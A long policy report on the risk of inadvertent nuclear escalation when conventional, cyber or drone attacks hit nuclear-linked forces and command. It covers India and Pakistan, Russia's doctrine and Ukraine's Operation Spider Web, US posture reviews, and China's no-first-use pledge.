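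Separate missile forces should reduce entanglement, because an Indian strike on a Fatah unit would be less likely to hit a nuclear one. But Indian radar operators would still have to tell a Fatah in flight from a nuclear missile of similar range. According to Akram, control of conventional and strategic forces is also now combined in Munir's office. If India attacked his headquarters to disrupt a conventional campaign, it would also be attacking someone near the top of the nuclear chain of command. Akram thinks that even a mistaken attack on either side's leadership or command "would probably trigger a nuclear response". He is a retired diplomat, not a spokesman, and Kidwai's four thresholds did not include an attack on leadership or command.

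India's nuclear forces are becoming quicker to use. Akram complains that India now stores missiles in sealed canisters, which let crews keep the warheads attached, and has put warheads on submarine missiles. Punjabi Jagran reported in June that SIPRI had classed 12 of India's roughly 190 warheads as deployed in 2026, the first time it had done so. Akram takes this as proof that India's no-first-use policy is hollow, but a state that intends to strike second could equally make these changes so that its weapons survive. In either case, India is giving up some of the protection against unauthorised use that separate storage provided. A submarine captain who loses contact will face much the same problem as the North Korean brigade commander in the previous section.

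Modi said after the war that India would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war and would not give in to nuclear blackmail. This policy was first tested on 10 November 2025, when a car exploded near Delhi's Red Fort and killed more than a dozen people. India called it terrorism but did not strike Pakistan, so the policy does not make retaliation automatic.

The clashes of 2026 have stayed small. On 18 July the Russian outlet Vesti, citing India's NDTV, reported a two-hour firefight in the Rajouri sector of the Line of Control, the first major breach of the ceasefire. In October each government summoned the other's top diplomat over a border incident. Pakistan accused Indian forces of killing two unarmed civilians, and India said those involved had crossed illegally, according to CNA's *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident* (2026). Akram expects a new war to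 begin at the level where the last one ended. Both governments would then lose the first three days, which gave them time to talk to Washington in 2025.

### The 1988 agreement on nuclear installations

India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites has lasted through all of these crises. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its enrichment plant. India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, promised in December 1985 not to carry out such attacks. The two foreign secretaries signed a written version on 31 December 1988, when Gandhi met Pakistan's new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, in Islamabad. Under the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), each country must refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or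 damage to," a nuclear installation in the other. The ban also covers indirect action and encouraging others to act. The two governments exchange lists of the sites' locations every 1 January, and did so for the 35th time in 2026, less than eight months after the war.

The text does not mention cyber operations, which hardly existed in 1988, but its wording gives fairly clear answers in some cases:

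| Action | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack meant to damage a reactor or enrichment plant | Yes, as "any action" |
| Cyber espionage at the same plant | No, because the aim is not damage |
| Malware that spreads there from another target | Probably not, because nobody aimed it at the plant |
| Attack on a store of nuclear warheads | Arguable |
| Attack on a nuclear headquarters, radar or communication link | No, unless the site also holds nuclear material |

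India and Pakistan have never confirmed that their 1988 agreement covers cyber attacks. Mehmood therefore proposes either a separate ban on disruptive cyber attacks against nuclear sites or an informal understanding that the agreement already covers them. Such a ban would be more specific than the voluntary UN norms on critical infrastructure, but it would still miss actions that damage a nuclear site without being "aimed" at doing so, and inadvertent escalation consists of those cases. The drone at Kirana Hills would not have broken the 1988 agreement either.

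The non-attack agreement arguably covers warhead stores, because its definition includes installations with nuclear material "in any form". In *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility "Non-Attack" Agreement*, Dalton (2017) thinks a broad reading would cover them, but finds it unimaginable that either country would list them and expects them to be high on both sides' target lists. Dalton considers the agreement largely symbolic. Mehmood replies that it gives commanders a reason to keep listed sites out of their plans and to ask political leaders before attacking one. He can only presume that the armed forces work this way, since their plans are secret.

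The lists are deliberately vague. The only published ones, from 1999, give positions in degrees and minutes, which Mehmood calculates can locate a site only to within 3 to 6 km. Each government also decides which sites to include. The agreement has survived partly because this discretion has let both sides avoid exposing their deterrents.

The agreement would be hard to extend to command sites. The headquarters of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division falls outside the agreement's definition of a protected site because it is an office, not a store of nuclear material. Diplomats could amend the definition, but Indian planners can avoid a bunker or relay station only if Pakistan has told India where it is. That would also give India the location it needs for a decapitation strike.

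## Russia and Ukraine: attacks on nuclear forces during a conventional war

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has damaged parts of two Russian nuclear systems, the early-warning radars and the long-range bombers. Russia had publicly declared that such attacks could lead it to use nuclear weapons, but it did not use them. Analysts can therefore compare a published condition for nuclear use with what happened when an attack arguably met it, whereas in South Asia they have to guess at most of the thresholds. It is harder to draw conclusions from this case about a state with ten weapons, because Russia has thousands.

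### What Russia's deterrence principles permit

Russia dropped the Soviet no-first-use pledge in 1993. Over the next decade, according to the French research institute Ifri (2025), Russian military theory extended nuclear deterrence to conventional wars of any scale. In June 2020 President Vladimir Putin approved the first nuclear deterrence principles that Russia had published, and in November 2024 he replaced them with a revised version.

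Russia's policy allows nuclear use in response to actions that affect sites it would need in order to retaliate. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists as one condition "actions by an adversary affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure" if disabling that infrastructure would "disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The 2020 policy has nearly the same wording in *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), a translation by the US research centre CNA. The condition was new to formal policy in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy*.

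The condition depends on how an action affects Russia's ability to retaliate, not on the type of weapon. Some English versions obscure this. The official translation of 2020 uses "attack", and the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's translation, *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), uses "strike". The Russian noun is *vozdeistvie*, which means an effect or influence on something and is also part of a common Russian military term for cyber operations.

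Experts at first disagreed about what the condition covered. Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, took it to mean a conventional strike in which US precision missiles would destroy Russian launchers and command centres, a scenario he thought far-fetched. Stefanovich (2020), in *Russia's Basic Principles and the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, took it to mean any kind of interference, and reported wide agreement among Russian experts that this included cyber attacks. Stefanovich's reading fits the Russian wording better, although the expert agreement he reported is not a government statement.

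Neither version of the principles lists the sites. Stefanovich's list includes civilian and military command posts, the bases of the nuclear forces and the early-warning system. Wan and colleagues consider a state's judgement of its own threshold especially subjective when it concerns critical infrastructure, and a foreign planner cannot know whether Russia would count a telephone exchange or a power station as one of the sites. Cyber espionage arguably does not "affect" a site, as long as the victim can recognise it as espionage.

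The 2024 version added that if a non-nuclear state commits aggression against Russia "with the participation or support of a nuclear state", Russia will treat it as a joint attack by both. Russia's 1995 promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states had made a similar exception for attacks in alliance with a nuclear state. The new rule was aimed at Western military support for Ukraine, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The Russian news site Pronedra points out that the rule is separate from the list of conditions for nuclear use. It determines who counts as an attacker, and one of the listed conditions would still have to apply.

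The revision also lowered the threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The 2020 text required a threat to "the very existence of the state", while the new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish institute PISM, judged that this did not make nuclear use in the current war more likely. The doctrine's conditions permit nuclear use but do not require it, and the president decides. North Korea's automatic-strike clause, as written, leaves no such choice.

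Russia had not changed its published nuclear principles again by the start of December 2026, according to Pronedra, though its officials kept talking about escalation. In October, Putin told a conference in Moscow that "increasingly harsh retaliatory measures" could lead to a point of no return (The Moscow Times, *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk*, 2026). In November, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council, wrote that Russia might have to launch a nuclear strike on Ukraine if Western states openly or secretly gave Ukraine nuclear weapons, according to Lenta.ru. The principles list the placing of nuclear weapons in a non-nuclear state as a danger to deter, but not as a condition for nuclear use.

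### The Viasat attack

About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a cyber attack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a European satellite network owned by the US company Viasat. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia. According to Wan, the probable target was the Ukrainian military's satellite communications. The attack also cut off internet customers in several NATO countries, and a German manufacturer lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines.

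The episode shows that a cyber attack on one country's army can spread within hours to systems in nuclear-armed alliances. It does not directly test Russia's conditions, because Ukraine was the victim. The United States, Britain and France could infer that Russia was willing to damage a commercial network that their allies used. They had no reason to see a threat to their nuclear forces, since nothing suggests that those forces depended on the network, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

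A similar Ukrainian attack on Russia would be more dangerous. Suppose Ukrainian hackers disabled a Russian satellite network to disrupt army communications at the front, and missile regiments also used the network as a backup. Under Russia's wording, the harm to the missile regiments could count even if the hackers did not know that the regiments used the network. Wan notes that other cyber operations in this war have set off false missile alarms. A false public alarm is much less serious than one inside a nuclear warning centre, but a false alarm during a network failure would make misinterpreted warning more likely.

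### The strikes on early-warning radars

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two of Russia's ballistic-missile warning radar sites. The attack at Armavir, in southern Russia, caused visible damage. The drone that attacked the site near Orsk, well over 1,000 km from Ukraine, seems to have done little harm. These attacks come closest to the hypothetical radar case at the start of this report.

A Ukrainian official told the *Washington Post* that Russia used the radars to watch Ukrainian missiles and drones. US officials doubted that the sites played any part in the war, and worried that Russia would think somebody was dismantling its deterrent. The Ukrainian explanation is more plausible for Armavir, which is near the Black Sea, than for Orsk, whose radar faces south towards Asia. Ukraine's purpose matters less here than what Russian officers could see, which was that a country the United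 States was arming had hit a radar that would warn them of US missiles.

According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned Washington that it was underestimating how serious a possible "asymmetrical" Russian response could be. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It had other radars and some warning satellites, the damage was limited, and no US attack seemed to be on its way.

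Those circumstances might not hold next time. *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) describes Russia's constellation of warning satellites as limited, so Russia relies more on its radars. If a drone had disabled the Armavir radar while NATO and Russian aircraft were shooting at each other, Russian commanders would have had to decide whether the gap in their coverage was a side effect of Ukraine's campaign or the first step of a larger attack.

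### Operation Spider Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bombers on the ground, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Its agents had smuggled small drones into Russia and hidden them in cargo trucks, which drivers parked near the airfields. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, a figure that CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age* repeats. The drones hit four bases, including one in the Arctic and one in Siberia. An attack on a fifth, in the Far East, failed. The operation took more than 18 months to plan.

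Accounts differ on what AI did. CSIS reported that the drones found and struck their targets independently, using software trained to recognise Russian aircraft. According to Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), developers reportedly used old Russian planes in museums as training data and programmed the drones to hit weak spots, though not all the details were known. The SBU said that operators flew the drones and software took over when a drone lost its signal. In all these accounts, people had chosen the bases and the types of aircraft long before the attack. Neither the software nor a human pilot could tell from a bomber's shape whether its next mission was nuclear.

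Ukraine first claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. Zelensky put the losses at 34% of Russia's cruise-missile bombers. Later checks against satellite images and video cut the number of aircraft hit by more than half, according to Gough (2025), in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, who counts around 15. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites open-source estimates of at least 22 destroyed or damaged. For the nuclear-capable bombers alone the range is narrower:

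| Estimate | Bombers hit |
|---|---|
| Starchak | At least seven Tu-95MS destroyed |
| CSIS | At least eight Tu-95 and three Tu-22M3 destroyed or damaged |
| Wan | 10–13 nuclear-capable bombers disabled |

Wan's figure comes from an article in the Russian outlet Pravda.ru, but it is consistent with the CSIS count, which is based on images. The Tu-95MS belongs to Russia's long-range nuclear force. The Tu-22M3 can carry nuclear weapons over shorter distances and is not part of that force.

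Ukraine had a clear conventional motive. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* notes that the targeted aircraft launched and coordinated missile attacks on Ukrainian cities. Russia had also sent 472 drones against Ukraine the night before. Ukrainian planners knew that the bombers had a nuclear role and that Russia had published its conditions for nuclear use, but they evidently expected no nuclear reply. If one had come, the escalation would have been inadvertent by the definition used here, even though the planners knew about the risk and had only underestimated it.

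Russian officials could have concluded, more alarmingly, that Ukraine was trying to weaken their nuclear deterrent or that the United States had helped. Kirill Dmitriev, a Kremlin envoy, wrote online that Ukraine had deliberately targeted nuclear assets and made a world war more likely, according to the National Security Journal. Russia's foreign ministry alleged that the West had supported the raid, which would make it a joint attack under the 2024 rule. Ukraine reportedly had not told Washington about the plan, but Russia could not verify that.

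The rest of the official reaction was restrained. The defence ministry acknowledged that several aircraft had caught fire and said its forces had repelled the other attacks. Ryabkov urged Washington and London to help stop further escalation, and Putin told President Trump by telephone that Russia would respond. Russia's response was a conventional attack about a week later, when it sent nearly 500 drones and missiles into Ukraine. The Soufan Center (2025) calls this a direct answer to the raid. CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed the posture of its nuclear forces.

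Some military bloggers openly called for a nuclear strike, according to Wan, and The EurAsian Times' *Nuclear Attack On Ukraine* describes bloggers' dismay at the mild response.

CSIS judged that the raid met the condition on critical infrastructure. The raid did not meet another condition, added in 2024, which allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross its border. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's thickest "red line" just went up in smoke* (2025) noted that the drones took off next to the bases and never crossed the border.

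### Why no nuclear reply followed

One explanation is that Russia's real threshold is much higher than its published one. The raid is not the only good evidence for this. Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region from August 2024, and Russia's defence ministry has reported shooting down hundreds of Ukrainian drones in a single night. Either could justify nuclear use under a strict reading of the doctrine, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Starchak argues that the doctrine is aimed at the United States and at preventing a global war. He also argues that Russia has used its bombers as conventional weapons for so long, first in Syria and then in Ukraine, that attacking them no longer carries a nuclear risk. Acton treats dual-use weapons as a source of danger, but the bombers' long conventional use may have made it easier for Russia to believe that Ukraine's motive was conventional.

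Russia's pattern of threats also supports Starchak's view. CSIS found that the Kremlin reacted mildly when Ukraine used its own drones to destroy nuclear-capable bombers in 2023. In November 2024, after Ukraine fired Western missiles at conventional targets in Russia, the Kremlin responded by launching a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads. Western involvement seems to have mattered more than whether the target was nuclear.

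A simpler explanation for Russia's restraint is that it could still retaliate. By CSIS's figures, Russia had about 65 bombers in its long-range nuclear force, with 586 of its 2,832 strategic warheads. If those 586 are spread evenly, losing eight bombers would leave Russia unable to deliver about 72 of them, or 2.5% of all its strategic warheads. Losing 34% of the bombers, Zelensky's figure, would raise that share to 7%. The raid did not touch the submarines and land-based missiles, which carry most of the rest. This casts doubt on the judgement that the raid met the doctrine's condition on critical infrastructure. Losing those aircraft did not "disrupt" a Russian nuclear response in any serious sense, so Russia may have been following its doctrine when it held back.

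Another possibility is that Russian leaders considered a nuclear reply but were stopped by fear of the consequences. *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) describes how foreign pressure worked in 2022. After Russia raised the readiness of its nuclear forces, the UN General Assembly voted to deplore the step. That autumn, when Russian troops were retreating, the leaders of China and India spoke against nuclear use, and Russia stated that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation". Podvig adds that nobody knows for certain whether Russia was considering nuclear use at the time.

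The evidence from 2022 shows that nuclear threats hurt Russia diplomatically, but it does not show that Putin wanted to carry one out in June 2025. A month before the raid, he said Russia had not needed nuclear weapons because its other forces were sufficient. Russia could bear the loss of a dozen aircraft because it still had thousands of warheads, and starting a nuclear war would have put those at risk. The intact arsenal therefore explains with the fewest assumptions why Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The other two explanations may also be true, since a government that can still retaliate has less reason to test its own threshold or China's patience.

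### What the next attacker can learn

Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council treats Spider Web as evidence that analysts exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation from conventional attacks. The raid refutes the view that any attack on nuclear forces automatically leads to nuclear war. Acton, however, expects alerts and threats to come before nuclear use, and worries most about cases where leaders fear that a larger attack will follow. Russia had little reason to fear one in June 2025. Ukraine could not launch a nuclear strike, and the United States, which could, was trying to arrange peace talks. The war therefore tested only one part of use-or-lose pressure, the loss of nuclear forces, and not the fear of an imminent attack.

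The lack of a Russian nuclear response to the loss of bombers shows that this loss fell below Russia's threshold for nuclear use at the time, but not by how much. Even if Ukraine burned more bombers every month without a nuclear response, it would learn little more about that threshold and nothing about how Russia would respond to attacks on missile silos. Gough warns that Kyiv may nonetheless conclude that silos and submarine bases are safe to attack, although they matter far more than bombers to Russia's ability to retaliate. At a workshop in February 2025, about 15 experts had estimated a 23% chance that Ukraine would deliberately damage a Russian nuclear-capable missile or launcher by the end of 2026.

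The record is also biased, because attackers choose targets they think they can hit without disaster. Ukraine had damaged two Tu-95MS bombers at the Engels base in 2022 and hit a store of their cruise missiles there in March 2025, so by June it had some idea of how Russia would react. The record omits attacks that planners rejected as too dangerous, although those would provide the most evidence about the threshold.

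Defenders can also misread years without an attack. According to Starchak, Russian planners left their bombers in the open partly because they assumed that fear of a nuclear reply would protect the aircraft. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* considers the failure of that assumption the most significant aspect of the raid. After such a failure, a government may build shelters, but it may also decide that its threats need to be more believable. Starchak expects that Russia might make up for its losses with other nuclear weapons that are not monitored. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

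The same raid would affect a state with a small arsenal very differently. Suppose the ten-weapon state from the earlier example keeps one weapon for each of ten aircraft, and drones destroy eight of the aircraft in a night. With a command channel that fails one time in a hundred, the state's chance of being unable to retaliate after a first strike rises from 12% to 64%. Massa makes an exception for cases like this, where a state loses a large part of its arsenal. The attacker might have intended only to stop conventional bombing, as Ukraine did, and might cite Spider Web as proof that such a raid was safe.

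The small state's leaders would also have fewer ways to respond. Russia could send a nuclear signal, such as a test launch, without much fear that the United States would disarm it. In *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025) argue that a state unsure of surviving a first strike cannot risk such limited signals, because fitting a few warheads to missiles as a warning may provoke the strike it fears. These states tend to plan to launch on warning. China is an exception. For decades it had far fewer weapons than the United States but planned only to retaliate, assuming that even a small chance of retaliation would deter an attack. But China was not losing its weapons to drones at the time, and a government with two aircraft left would have to decide whether that assumption still held.

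## The United States and China: what each says about non-nuclear attacks

On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has never made that promise, and in 2018 it published a list of non-nuclear attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. In a conventional war over Taiwan, each country would have reason to attack satellites, command posts and missiles that the other also needs for nuclear retaliation. US planners would have to guess whether China would keep its pledge after such an attack, and Chinese planners how seriously to take the American list.

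### The US clause of 2018

Under President Obama, the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review limited US nuclear use to "extreme circumstances" and did not define them. The Trump administration kept the phrase in 2018 but added that extreme circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". It gave these examples:

- attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners;
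- attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or the systems that warn of an attack and assess it.

The list is open-ended. In *“WannaCry” About Trump’s Nuclear Posture Review?*, Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on nuclear proliferation, compares the new category to a basket that officials will fill over time, and he fears that it will come to include quite ordinary events.

The US clause applies to attacks that are "significant" and "strategic", and US officials would decide afterwards whether an attack was either. Unlike Russia's published condition, it does not depend on whether the attack would disrupt retaliation. It also applies regardless of the attacker's motive, so it would cover Acton's case of an enemy who disables early-warning satellites only to help conventional missiles get through.

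The clause also lists targets without specifying the means of attack, so a missile, malware or a swarm of AI-guided drones would qualify if it did enough damage. General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nevertheless told reporters that the document did not support the idea of a nuclear response to a cyber attack. A leaked draft had suggested otherwise by referring to strategic attacks on US NC3 in space and cyberspace. The administration deleted those words from the final version, but Lewis thinks the deletion obscured the meaning without changing it. Lewis's reading is better, since malware that shut down a warning centre would plainly be an attack on a warning system. Selva may have been thinking of cyber attacks in general, most of which fall well outside the clause. At the Pentagon briefing on the review, according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme'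 Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018), the undersecretary for policy, John Rood, declined to discuss hypothetical cases such as a massive cyber attack.

The clause applies mainly to nuclear-armed states. The United States also promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them if those states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it. In 2010 it reserved the right to revise that promise if biological weapons became more dangerous. In 2018 it extended the reservation to every technology that could be used for a non-nuclear strategic attack.

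### Vaguer wording in 2022 and no new wording in 2026

The Biden administration still held that nuclear weapons help deter some non-nuclear attacks, but it deliberately stopped giving examples of them. According to the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States needs nuclear weapons to deter nuclear attack and also "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". An official summary, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Strategy and Policy*, confirms that these include attacks by non-nuclear means. A Pentagon official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden’s Shift on Nuclear Policy* said only that the range was very narrow and the bar for nuclear use very high.

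The administration also considered two stricter policies, no first use and "sole purpose", under which nuclear weapons would exist only to deter or answer nuclear attack. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it rejected both as too risky because adversaries could do strategic damage with non-nuclear weapons.

Bugos (2022), in *Biden’s Nuclear Posture Straddles Obama, Trump Policies*, judged the new policy narrower than the 2018 one. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* stressed that it still allowed nuclear use against the full spectrum of threats. Both can be true because the administration promised to respond with nuclear weapons to fewer attacks, but did not exclude attacks by any kind of weapon. A drawback of the 2022 text is that it omits the 2018 examples, from which a Chinese officer would have learned that US warning satellites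 were especially dangerous targets.

The second Trump administration has not replaced either text. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he planned no formal posture review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good". Two weeks later another official told Congress that the Pentagon was conducting a narrower "nuclear strategy review". Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, reports that this review covers how many weapons the United States needs against Russia and China together, and whether it should have more for regional wars.

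In August Colby said that the Pentagon would not make the review public. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, said that declaratory policy had not changed, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). The Arms Control Association (2026) took this to mean that the United States would still consider using nuclear weapons first after a non-nuclear strategic attack. The law requires the Pentagon to report on new guidance for nuclear use before putting it into effect, but the report may reveal little.

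By early December 2026 the Pentagon had published nothing from the review. On 24 November two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, urged the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to abandon the review's expected emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and usually smaller yields than strategic ones. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes their warning that leaders may find such weapons more "usable".

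The word "unchanged" is ambiguous because the latest published policy, Biden's, gives no examples, while Colby praised the 2018 policy, which does. A foreign government cannot tell from these statements whether the United States still singles out attacks on NC3, so the safest assumption for Chinese planners is that it does.

The forces behind the policy may change even if the policy does not. According to press reports, the review will reduce the emphasis on damage limitation, the plan to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they are launched. The Arms Control Association welcomes this in *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), because such plans give Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis. The change would also reduce the danger of Acton's damage-limitation window. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that the United States will give up damage limitation.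 He told Breaking Defense that the country was only postponing the problem of pursuing damage limitation against two rivals at once.

Correll also wants a more varied set of launchers in each region, so that an enemy cannot be sure which weapons are there. He argues that this raises an enemy's threshold for considering nuclear use. But an enemy who does not know which launchers are nuclear can also destroy a nuclear one unintentionally, or mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one. Colby seems aware of the second danger. In a speech reported in Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026), he said that one side could mistake a military move for preparations for a total attack and respond on a far greater scale than the other expected.

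### Does a nuclear threat protect nuclear command?

Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defense secretary in 2018, called the clause "stabilizing" and said it would make nuclear use by anyone less likely. The argument is that preventing an attack on NC3 justifies an alarming threat, because such an attack could leave a president unable to see or respond to a nuclear strike. The clause also addresses a complaint about vague thresholds, because it alerts enemy planners to targets they might otherwise regard as conventional.

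Lewis finds the threat hard to believe. A cyber attack that crippled US nuclear command would leave the president in a poor position to start a nuclear war, with fewer usable weapons and perhaps no reliable knowledge of which ones still worked. A failed attack would pose a different problem, because it would reveal an intention to disarm the United States but kill nobody. Investigators might also be fairly sure, but not certain, that Moscow or Beijing was responsible.

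Supporters can reply that a threat of nuclear retaliation need not be very believable to deter. An attacker compares the gain from the attack with the loss from a nuclear war multiplied by the chance of one. If the loss would be a thousand times the gain, any chance above 0.1% makes the attack not worth the risk. But this argument implies that almost nobody would attack a nuclear power's forces, and Ukraine burned Russian bombers that a published doctrine seemed to protect. Ukrainian planners evidently thought the chance of nuclear war was close to zero, or did not calculate in this way.

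A better defence of the clause is that the United States would be responding to an apparent nuclear threat as well as to the cyber attack. In the middle of a war, the sudden loss of warning satellites and command links would suggest that a nuclear strike might follow, and leaders who feared one would act on that fear whether or not a policy document mentioned it. On this view, the clause warns of a danger that exists anyway. That supports publishing a warning about NC3, but not including civilian infrastructure in it, because even a severe power cut does not suggest that missiles are about to arrive.

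Critics also say that the clause lowers the nuclear threshold. Senator Deb Fischer denied this in Fox News' *Pentagon unveils Nuclear Posture Review*, arguing that the United States had always kept the option of a nuclear response to significant non-nuclear attacks. Fischer is right that the option already existed, since the 2010 review did not adopt a no-first-use policy. But naming an option makes it more familiar to officials and may create an expectation that a president will use it. Lewis wrote that other governments might follow the American example, and two years later Russia publicly listed attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response among its conditions for using nuclear weapons. Russian officials had worried about such attacks long before 2018, so the timing is weak evidence that they were copying the United States.

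How Washington would apply the clause is as uncertain as how Pyongyang would apply its law. In March 2026, waves of drones flew over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, home to three squadrons of B-52 bombers, for about a week. Their operators were unidentified, and Liang reports that the drones resisted jamming. The United States was at war with Iran at the time. That month, Correll told Congress about new requirements for protecting US bases, with Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers in mind. The drones attacked nothing, and officials treated them as a security problem. If one had carried explosives and set a bomber on fire, the United States would have had to decide whether that was a "significant" attack.

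### China's pledge and what it leaves open

In 1964, China promised not to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time or under any circumstances". It also promised never to use them against states that have none. It has repeated both promises ever since, including in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. In 2024, it proposed a no-first-use treaty among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons.

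China had then tested only one nuclear device and had no missile to carry a warhead. It could not have won a nuclear exchange, and US officials were discussing whether to destroy its nuclear plants. China gave up little by promising restraint, and the promise may have made attacking it seem less urgent. This runs against the pessimistic argument about young arsenals, which implies that such a new nuclear state should have wanted a low threshold for using nuclear weapons.

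As worded, the pledge excludes a nuclear response to any non-nuclear act:

| Event | US policy | China's pledge, as worded |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber espionage in a nuclear network | Not an attack, if the victim can tell | No nuclear response |
| Cyber attack that disables nuclear command | Nuclear response possible | No nuclear response |
| Conventional strike on a warning radar | Nuclear response possible | No nuclear response |
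| Conventional strike that destroys nuclear missiles | Nuclear response possible | No nuclear response |
| False warning of a nuclear attack | Nuclear response possible | Nuclear response possible, if leaders believe the warning |

Few foreign planners would rely on the table's third column. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked targets on its territory with conventional missiles. The Chinese government called this his personal opinion. A 2004 Chinese manual on missile operations discusses lowering the threshold for nuclear deterrence if a stronger enemy threatens conventional attacks on nuclear power stations, large dams or major cities. Analysts disagree about whether this means using nuclear weapons or only threatening to. The Pentagon judged in its 2023 report on China's military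 that China would probably consider a nuclear strike after a non-nuclear attack that threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or their command.

In *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), the political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel concluded from Chinese writings that China was unlikely to abandon its no-first-use pledge but was allowing limited ambiguity about it. They argued that if US officers cannot be sure the pledge covers a conventional attack on Chinese nuclear forces, they have a reason not to attempt one, and China avoids the cost of building a much larger arsenal. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* accepted that China's declared policy had not changed but complained that China was not open about the scale of its nuclear build-up.

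Since then China has built a much larger arsenal anyway. The Pentagon estimated in 2022 that China probably intended to have at least 1,000 deliverable warheads by 2030. China has also built several hundred missile silos and is developing the means to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land. Chinese experts regard launch on warning as consistent with no first use, because the enemy would have fired first. But if a cyber attack or a fault produced a convincing false alarm, China could use nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were keeping their no-first-use pledge.

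The United States and China have no agreement covering non-nuclear attacks that might lead to nuclear use. In 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*, but they did not publicly discuss which non-nuclear attacks might lead to that decision.

### Missiles and command centres with two roles

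China's land-based missiles belong to its Rocket Force, which operates nuclear and conventional weapons side by side. The clearest case of entanglement is the DF-26, a road-mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 km. It can reach Guam and hit ships at sea, and its crews can reportedly swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one in the field. Older versions of the shorter-range DF-21 come in separate nuclear and conventional types that look similar from above.

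In a war over Taiwan, US forces would want to destroy DF-26 launchers to protect their bases and aircraft carriers. Suppose one launcher in ten has a nuclear warhead (an invented figure). If US forces destroy 20 launchers chosen at random, the chance that they hit no nuclear weapon is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A campaign against conventional missiles would therefore probably destroy at least one nuclear missile, and on average two. Losing two warheads out of several hundred would hardly weaken China's deterrent, but Chinese commanders would not know whether US forces would stop at two.

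Command centres are more valuable than launchers and harder to replace. The Rocket Force groups its brigades under regional bases, several of which command both nuclear and conventional units. A headquarters that sends targets to conventional DF-26 crews may therefore also relay launch orders to intercontinental missiles. Foreign analysts do not know how far the nuclear and conventional units share cables, radios and staff. China may have separated the most important links, which would make a strike less harmful than outsiders fear, but it has good reasons not to reveal how.

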